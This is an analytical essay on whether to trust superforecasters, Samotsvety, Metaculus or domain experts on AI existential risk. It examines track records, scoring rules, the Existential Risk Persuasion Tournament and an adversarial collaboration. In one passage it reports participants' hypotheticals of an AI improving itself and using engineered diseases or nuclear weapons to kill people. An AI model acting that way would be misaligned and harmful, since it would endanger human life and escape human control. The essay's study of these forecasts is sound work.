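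Lifland admitted bias about Samotsvety but was fairly confident that it deserved to rank above the superforecasters, probably most of all on AI. The main evidence came from INFER, where Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin held three of the top four places and no superforecaster outperformed them. Lifland also pointed to two superforecaster predictions that had looked wrong in advance.

A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that it would not, while Lifland gave 55%. Their Brier scores on that forecast are 0.71 and 0.30, and the likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.16, or 2.8 to 1 in Lifland's favour. Lifland acknowledged that Metaculus's forecast was similar to his, so this counts as much for Metaculus as for Samotsvety. Samotsvety also ranked fourth on Insight Prediction, a small prediction market, but that was because of one large bet on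 the same event, so the ranking adds little evidence.

The other prediction was about the Delta wave of COVID-19. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of daily cases would go above 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would go above 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence but still thought 2% was far too low. The superforecasters did badly on the lower threshold, with a Brier score of 0.74, but cases never reached the higher one, so the 2% forecast scores well under any ordinary scoring rule.

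Lifland's own record further weakens the Delta example. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (Lifland, 2022), Lifland admits to consistently underestimating COVID waves after the first because of a naive model of herd immunity. Lifland's early results on AI were also ordinary, with 70th place out of 146 in a 2022 contest about AI progress.

Lifland gave Metaculus little weight mainly because of its incentives. The site's main leaderboard rewarded people for forecasting on a huge number of questions, which encourages shallow work. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Anyone can open an account, too, and giving more weight to users with better records had helped only slightly. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted forecast had an average log score of 0.438 when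 the questions resolved, against 0.426 for the ordinary community forecast. (Higher is better on Metaculus' version of the score.)

Metaculus has since introduced a leaderboard that ranks people by their average accuracy compared with others on the same questions, which gives forecasters some reward for working carefully on a few questions. Regardless of the incentives, the combined forecast was hard to beat. Lifland, who was ninth on Metaculus' overall leaderboard in 2022, was pleased to have done about as well as the community when questions closed.

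### Replies from other forecasters

Several forecasters answered Lifland in the comments. One objected that it is easy in hindsight to find cases where even an elite group was obviously wrong, and said a fair test would fix the list of questions in advance. Lifland agreed, but said such a test was hard to carry out because most superforecaster predictions are private. The public page showed only about five predictions at a time, and Lifland had looked at it on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years. Lifland wanted a tournament between Samotsvety, superforecasters and any other interested team.

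The same commenter suggested that superforecasters hadn't tried very hard on the Delta question, which had seemed easy to anyone following COVID closely. A superforecaster in the discussion strongly agreed that this happens, and said that nobody pays superforecasters to study every question in depth. This person placed superforecasters between Metaculus and an ideal group, and said that Samotsvety seemed close to the ideal but lacked the other two groups' diversity and more sophisticated methods of combining forecasts.

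If superforecasters do worse than Samotsvety because they spend ten minutes on a question that Samotsvety spends hours on, Samotsvety's forecast is still the better one to use. But that advantage should disappear on questions where the superforecasters also work hard, and they spent four months on the XPT.

People also compared the two groups when the XPT results came out. One reply listed reasons to prefer the superforecasters' numbers: there were many more of them, they had incentives to do well, and those who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk. The reply's points in Samotsvety's favour were guesses that its members had spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology.

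The difference in group size matters little if members of a group share errors. Lifland's description of the forecasters somewhat supports the guess about technical knowledge, since about five of them had some expertise in AI. It is less clear that they had spent longer on the question. Most had read Carlsmith's report, which they discussed section by section over a few weekly meetings, but those short of time had skimmed it or watched a talk. The XPT lasted much longer, though AI was only one of the risks its participants had to consider.

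Samotsvety's recruitment is a further reason for caution. Lifland's separate figures for the five forecasters less engaged in effective altruism cover more than takeover.

| Question | All 11 | The 5 less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
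| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% |

The five were at least as confident as the whole group that very powerful AI would arrive this century, but thought it much less likely to end badly. So if recruitment through effective altruism raised Samotsvety's estimates, the effect came mostly from beliefs about how dangerous such AI would be, and hardly at all from beliefs about whether it will arrive by 2100. INFER's questions about job postings and chip exports can't show which view of the danger is right.

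The 14% is also fragile, since dropping the highest and lowest forecasts presumably leaves only three of the five. The five forecasters weren't independent of the others either. They had taken part in the same discussions, and several had become more involved in effective altruism after joining.

### Why scores from different sites don't compare

Superforecasters' and Metaculus' Brier scores are hard to compare because they come from different questions, and some questions are much harder than others. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters score 0.086. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus' weighted forecast scored 0.107 and its unweighted forecast scored 0.108.

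A forecaster can get a much better (lower) Brier score than a more skilled one if their questions have more predictable outcomes. Someone who knows the true chance of every event would average 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. Someone who wrongly says 20% for every event with a 5% chance would average 0.07.

Raw Brier scores can also mislead within Samotsvety, because its members answered different questions. On Good Judgment Open, which uses the doubled version of the Brier score, Kapur has 0.276 and Mann has 0.156, where lower is better. Kapur's score is about a quarter lower than the median of 0.372 on Kapur's questions. But it is higher than the median of 0.246 on Mann's questions, so raw scores alone would make Kapur, a certified superforecaster, look worse than an ordinary user of the site.

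Metaculus has a similar problem with its forecasts about AI. Critics described its performance on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance. Metaculus replied that its Brier score of 0.207 is not equivalent to flipping a coin, which would score 0.25 (lower is better). But 0.207 is nearly twice its score of 0.107 for questions on all subjects in 2021. We can't tell from these two averages whether questions about AI are harder or Metaculus users are worse at them.

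Comparing forecasters with the median on the same questions removes much of the difference in difficulty, but the result still depends on who else answered and how early, and on which questions the forecaster picked. Over 139 questions on Good Judgment Open, Lifland scored 0.23 against a median of 0.301. Lifland says this gap is somewhat inflated. Lifland sometimes chose questions because the community seemed very wrong about them, after tips from other forecasters.

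Researchers have better ways to adjust for question difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) mentions methods ranging from simple standardised scores to item-response theory, which examiners also use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. These methods need some link between the sets of questions, such as people who have answered questions from both.

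Track records are still useful. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu describe growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. The records of Samotsvety, the superforecasters and Metaculus all show real skill, but ranking the three against each other is much harder.

### How many shared questions it would take

Suppose Samotsvety and a group of superforecasters held the tournament that Lifland wanted. On each question, the organisers would subtract one group's Brier score from the other's, and then they would average the differences. Say one group is truly better by 0.02 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.15/√*n*. For the true difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, *n*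 has to be (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)², or about 216.

With 216 questions, the better group would have only an even chance of showing a significant lead, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. An 80% chance would require about 440 questions, which we get by replacing the 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84.

The assumptions are illustrative, but Lifland's INFER scores suggest they are roughly the right size. Lifland beat the crowd by an average of 0.038, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Two groups that both beat the crowd probably differ by less than that average.

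| True difference | Standard deviation | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 216 | 440 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 96 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 864 | 1,770 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 384 | 785 |

These figures also depend on the questions being independent, which they rarely are. For example, in early 2022 Lifland received separate scores for a forecast of how much money US tech startups would raise in the second half of 2021 and a forecast about private US tech companies in the same six months. If the differences between the groups had an average correlation of only 0.01 from one question to another, 440 questions would provide about as much information as 82 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 100.

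This limit affects real comparisons. At the end of 2024, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with the best forecasting bot on 96 questions. The professionals did better, but a lead at least that large would occur about 8% of the time between equally good forecasters, so the result was not statistically significant.

Winning a large forecasting tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests with 100 questions. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 only about three times in four. In contests among 300 forecasters with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th best, and the very best never won. The very best all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while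 a few of the many weaker forecasters were lucky enough to err repeatedly in the right direction.

When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, which isn't true of people who read the same news. Samotsvety's record is more convincing than a single win in such a simulation, because the team won two seasons in a row and was leading a third, and luck is a poor explanation for that. But its wins over other INFER teams don't show how Samotsvety compares with superforecasters as a group.

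### The contests on Astral Codex Ten

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has since run something close to the shared test. Each January, readers gave probabilities for several dozen events in the coming year, and volunteers scored them when the year ended. *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) covers the first contest, and *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) covers the second, which included Samotsvety, superforecasters and Metaculus. The table gives the percentile each would have reached among the contestants.

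| Forecast | 2022 (508 entrants, 61 questions) | 2023 (about 3,300 entrants, 50 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th (12 people) | between 95th and 98th (56 people) |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th |
| Samotsvety | – | 98th |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5th |

Samotsvety beat the superforecasters in 2023, as Lifland would have expected. It did much better than a typical superforecaster but only slightly better than the average of their forecasts, which is the fairer comparison for a team. Metaculus, which Lifland had ranked near the bottom, beat both. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Metaculus is probably better than Samotsvety most of the time.

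This ranking is limited evidence of who forecasts better, for several reasons. One member made Samotsvety's forecasts and showed them to the rest of the team, who had no objections. The team also submitted them after the deadline for legal reasons, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January. Contestants in the main round could spend no more than five minutes on a question, while Metaculus combined forecasts from people with no such limit.

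Fifty questions are also far too few. If the per-question difference in Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average difference over 50 questions has a standard error of 0.021, about as large as the difference we were hoping to detect. The prediction markets fell from the 99.5th percentile to the 89th in a year, although the markets in the first contest were mostly tiny. Five of the top fifteen contestants from 2022 entered again, and their average result was the 88th percentile. Some of the leaders in 2022 had also deliberately made their forecasts more extreme, accepting a worse expected score for a better chance of winning.

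The 2023 contest appears to be the only one to score all three on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025) announced a later edition, in which Alexander was most interested in comparing forecasting bots with the best human entrants.

Even taken at face value, the 2023 results don't support Samotsvety's estimate of AI risk. Metaculus made the most accurate forecasts that year, and its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is now about 9%. Someone who deferred to Metaculus would worry more than the XPT superforecasters did, but much less than Samotsvety.

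## The 2022 tournament and its scores three years later

The XPT gave its participants four months, while most contestants in the Astral Codex Ten contest could spend only five minutes on a question. Some of the XPT's shorter-run questions have since resolved. The tournament produced two kinds of evidence about whom to trust. The organisers could calculate straight away how well people predicted each other's forecasts, and in 2025 they first measured how well people had predicted real events.

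### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding for the tournament in 2021, when the pandemic and the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* had drawn attention to threats to human survival. Ord had given a probability for each threat, and people often quoted his numbers although they were one person's opinion. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute and a superforecaster. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview in which he explains the tournament's design.

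Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. In the third stage, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could update again. Participants gave reasons as well as numbers at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

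Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more of them if they wanted.

Teams argued about whether very capable AI systems would arrive in time and whether they could kill people on a large enough scale. Hadshar lists the main points. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants said that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might improve its own abilities, and might need to succeed only once.

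The organisers paid people for persuading others as well as for forecasting. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Forecasts of events after 2030 would take too long to check, so for those the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

The quality of the debate varied. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters who answered that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Several participants described their experience in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and never felt connected to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls because comment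 threads seemed a poor way to discuss something so complicated.

Commenters also pointed out that about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These differences affect how we should read the XPT experts' high estimates, and they raise the same worry about recruitment as Samotsvety's estimates do.

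The two sides moved a little closer on AI. In the first stage, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger gives little weight to even this movement, because people who had read each other's arguments weren't making independent forecasts.

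### Rewarding people for predicting each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of against what happened. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that work separately, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. The organiser can calculate everyone's score as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about the year 2100.

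If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best chance of matching them is to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

People could settle on a lazy answer instead. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them can gain by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always builds the serious model and reports its answer, then 500 million is the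 only stable answer.

This argument also assumes that people who do the work expect others who do it to reach the same answer. That assumption fits the XPT poorly, because superforecasters and experts both spent months on the questions and still disagreed by a factor of eight about extinction from AI.

The paper also gives a formal model, in which a forecaster chooses the forecast *f* that maximises

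−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here θ is the true answer, *m* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort. The forecaster does best by reporting an average of what they think is true, weighted by α, and what they expect others to say, weighted by π. Because the model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, these two numbers are the same, and the forecaster reports an honest estimate.

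The result changes if a forecaster thinks the others are biased. Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 20%, expects the others to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. This person would report (20% + 4 × 5%)/5, or 8%. Karger and colleagues reply that this worry shouldn't arise in a group of proven forecasters, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But we are trying to find out whether they are also well calibrated about AI risk.

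The XPT avoided part of this problem. As Hadshar explains, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Someone who thought everyone else was badly wrong could therefore say so and still get an excellent score.

### Whether good predictors of people are good forecasters

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast the June 30 values of ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prize in a random draw.

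The table shows how far each group's median error was below the control group's average error, in standard deviations, so higher numbers are better. The control group's own median is above zero because a few people with very large errors raised its average.

| Group | People | Using only the middle estimate | Using the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
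| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

People who tried to match superforecasters did as well on the main measure as people who tried to be right. They did slightly worse on the second measure, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups clearly beat the control group.

The experiment is good evidence that the incentive works on short-run questions. It doesn't show that the people who match others best are also the most accurate, which is the claim we need for the XPT. Other research somewhat supports that claim. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that a measure of how similar people's forecasts are to their peers' can identify talented forecasters before any question resolves, although past accuracy is still the best predictor of future accuracy. *The Forecasting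 Proficiency Test* describes such measures as almost as effective as scoring people against real results.

These measures can have an advantage over scores based on real results. A good forecaster who gives events a 10% chance will score badly on about one in ten of them, and *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that this kind of luck adds error to ordinary scores. Comparing forecasters with the combined forecast of their peers removes that luck.

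But the method works only if the crowd is roughly right. Crowds of forecasters usually are roughly right about next month's oil price, and we can check their forecasts, but nobody has shown that they are roughly right about events 75 years away.

### The best predictors gave lower risks

In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This was true among both superforecasters and experts, and for every source of catastrophe and extinction, not only AI. Hadshar compares the top fifth of predictors in each group with the group as a whole.

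| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

Among those best at predicting people, most of the disagreement about catastrophe disappears, with superforecasters putting the probability at about 2% and experts at 3%. If skill at predicting people is a sign of good judgement about AI, this would break the tie in favour of the low estimates.

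However, the score may only measure how well people know the majority view. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar reports that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so it isn't surprising that they know what their colleagues think. Their higher scores are therefore little reason to prefer them to the experts.

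Social knowledge explains less of the pattern within each group, but people's tendency to assume that others think as they do might help explain it. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about it in the long run. Suppose two participants believe the risk is 2% and 25%, and guess that others would say 3% and 15%, respectively. If the crowd's median is 2%, the first person scores better. That would be true even if the actual risk were 25%, because the score depends only on the crowd, so the result in this example isn't evidence of which participant is right about the risk.

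Agreement with the majority can't explain everything, though. Someone who does well only by sharing the typical opinion should have an estimate near the median, and the best predictors were below it. The top superforecasters' median for extinction was less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top five experts' median was 0.24%, lower than both the superforecasters' median and their own group's. Perhaps people who are careful with small probabilities are also careful when they estimate other people's opinions. But these medians come from only sixteen superforecasters and five experts, and one or two different experts in the top fifth could have changed the result.

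Reciprocal scoring also gives people little reason to use knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other team will probably discover the same fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but it wouldn't work for a specialist's sense of how AI systems behave, which other people might hear about at length and still not believe.

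A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called this kind of score a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They proposed giving it credibility only where it reduces noise or bias in people's estimates, or helps to predict things we can measure objectively. By that test, the finding about AI risk has little credibility so far. It is a small reason to lower the experts' figure, but it can't be applied to Samotsvety's figure because Samotsvety was not one of the groups in the tournament.

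### How accurate the two groups were

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. This gap wasn't statistically significant and is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

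Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the largest gap between groups. For these questions, using a group's combined forecast instead of one person's mattered much more than which group you chose.

The groups outperformed the public but did less well against two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Individual participants beat neither formula. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change formula, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. An AI catastrophe would be a sharp break from anything in the historical record, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that either group can foresee such breaks.

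The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. It is hard to tell from such questions who is more skilled. If one person gives a 1% chance to each of twenty independent events, another gives 3%, and none of them happens, the results favour the first person by only 1.5 to 1.

The report also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The people who did best on the 38 questions were not noticeably more or less worried about AI than the people who did worst.

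This finding doesn't rule out a modest relationship between skill and risk estimates. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck on a small set of questions makes any real relationship look weaker. If only half of the variation in people's scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14.

The lack of an observed link between accuracy and lower risk estimates weakens the case for trusting the best predictors of other people's views. If those people were much better forecasters and also gave much lower risks, we would expect accurate forecasters in general to give lower risks, and they didn't. The link might still exist but be too weak to detect. For example, if reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy with risk estimates,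 the correlation between those two would be −0.15.

Karger had predicted something like this in the 2024 interview, saying that the scores would be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts on others. The organisers had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar, so the two groups would get similar scores whichever was right about 2100.

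Superforecasters and experts were also fairly close on when AI would reach various levels of ability. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed far more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Questions that resolve within three years mostly test beliefs about ability, where the two groups were closest.

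### The four questions about AI

The two groups' scores differed most clearly on AI. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
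|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) to get odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. A reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be the better judges of AI progress would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were better.

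But the results were not independent. The language models that did well on one test did well on the others for much the same reasons, including larger training runs and better training methods. A forecaster who expected slow AI progress in 2022 would therefore have made four forecasts that were too low because of a single mistake.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about 1 chance in 32,000 that all four would happen. The superforecasters would surely have rejected that number, because if AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, it probably also does well on MATH.

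The opposite extreme is to treat the four results as one observation of the speed of AI progress. The natural summary is then the geometric mean of the ratios, the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1. A different calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose all four results would happen if progress was fast and none if it was slow. Each group's probability for any one result would then be its probability of fast progress. Using the averages in the table, that is 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

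The true ratio is probably somewhat above 2.8 to 1, because the four results aren't perfectly correlated. A model could have mastered MMLU, where each question has four answers to choose from, without mastering the Olympiad, which requires long proofs. The formula for correlated errors gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the evidence from any two of the questions has a correlation of 0.8, the four are worth about 1.2 independent questions, and the ratio is about 3.4 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.6 questions, and the ratio is 5.3 to 1, which is still much closer to 2.8 than to 65.

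A ratio of 2.8 to 1 is useful but not decisive. It would shift equal weights on the two groups to 74% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. If those weights also applied to AI catastrophe, the linear pool of the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13% would rise from 7.1% to 9.4%. A ratio of 65 to 1 would have raised it to 11.9%, almost the experts' figure.

It is also unclear from these figures how much of the experts' lead on AI came from understanding AI. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.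 Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would also have beaten the superforecasters on AI but done worse than them on green technology.

The likelihood ratio also compares superforecasters with the XPT's experts, so it isn't direct evidence about Samotsvety. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters and made better forecasts about AI, but this doesn't justify giving more weight to Samotsvety for being more worried still, because accuracy in the tournament had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-run risk. Karger noticed that even among the experts, people with different expectations about the cost of training AI didn't seem to disagree much about the danger. Samotsvety's weight should depend on the accuracy of its own forecasts of AI progress.

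More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. The ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour if he has, but only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.91) in the superforecasters' favour if he hasn't.

### Karger's view of which group to trust

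Rodriguez asked Karger which group deserves more weight, and Karger declined to choose. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, so a reader might reasonably prefer them. But that record comes from fairly normal times, and if AI is changing the world very fast, perhaps only people who work on it can keep up.

Karger also resisted picking a number between the two, because the truth may not lie between them. People have little practice with very small probabilities, and researchers can't easily test whether anyone estimates them well, because such events rarely happen.

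A survey of the public that the organisers ran alongside the tournament shows how serious this problem could be. Respondents first gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When the organisers showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten other rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some respondents were probably just choosing the smallest number on the list, because when the organisers removed the rarest examples, several chose the lowest one left. Superforecasters and experts might be harder to influence, since they have more experience with probabilities or had already formed a view, but at the time of the interview nobody had tried the experiment on them.

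Who chose to take part could have skewed the medians in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the experts' median too low. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, which suggests the superforecasters' median may be too high.

Karger is right that the answer could be outside the range of the two groups' estimates, but that alone doesn't show whether it is higher or lower. Small-number bias suggests that both estimates are too high, while the absence of some experts suggests that one is too low. Someone who needs a single figure and has no view about which bias is larger has little reason to choose one outside that range, and the results on AI progress are a modest reason to choose one closer to the experts' estimate.

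Karger advises trying both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates to see whether the decision changes. The example in the interview is a paper by Matt Clancy on whether scientific research does more good than harm once we count the dangers of new technology. Clancy's conclusions depended heavily on which group's estimates the calculation used. Karger thinks we should be less confident in a conclusion when that happens.

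Other decisions do not depend on which group one defers to. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They may have done so because they believed that work on AI had received too little money.

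## Forecasters who studied the AI risk arguments at length

Some readers of the XPT results thought the superforecasters gave low estimates because they hadn't spent long enough on AI. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. If so, superforecasters should become more worried as they learn more, and when skilled forecasters disagree, a reader could defer to those who have studied the subject most.

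Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

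Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below 1 million or annual world economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

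| | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 (median) | 1% | 32% |

The sceptics spent far more time than the concerned experts, and their median estimate hardly changed. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried expert.

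Many of the changes in the forecasts had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six of the concerned experts lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One sceptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

Another sceptic thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised their current forecast must be too low, so they multiplied it by ten. This was good reasoning, because a forecaster who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

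The question about 60% of humanity dying tested whether the strict definition of existential catastrophe had caused the disagreement. With the less extreme event, the ratio between the two medians fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 to 31 percentage points. The sceptics therefore didn't just doubt that AI would kill the last few survivors. But the question doesn't cover a takeover that leaves most people alive. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

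### Whether the two sides understood each other

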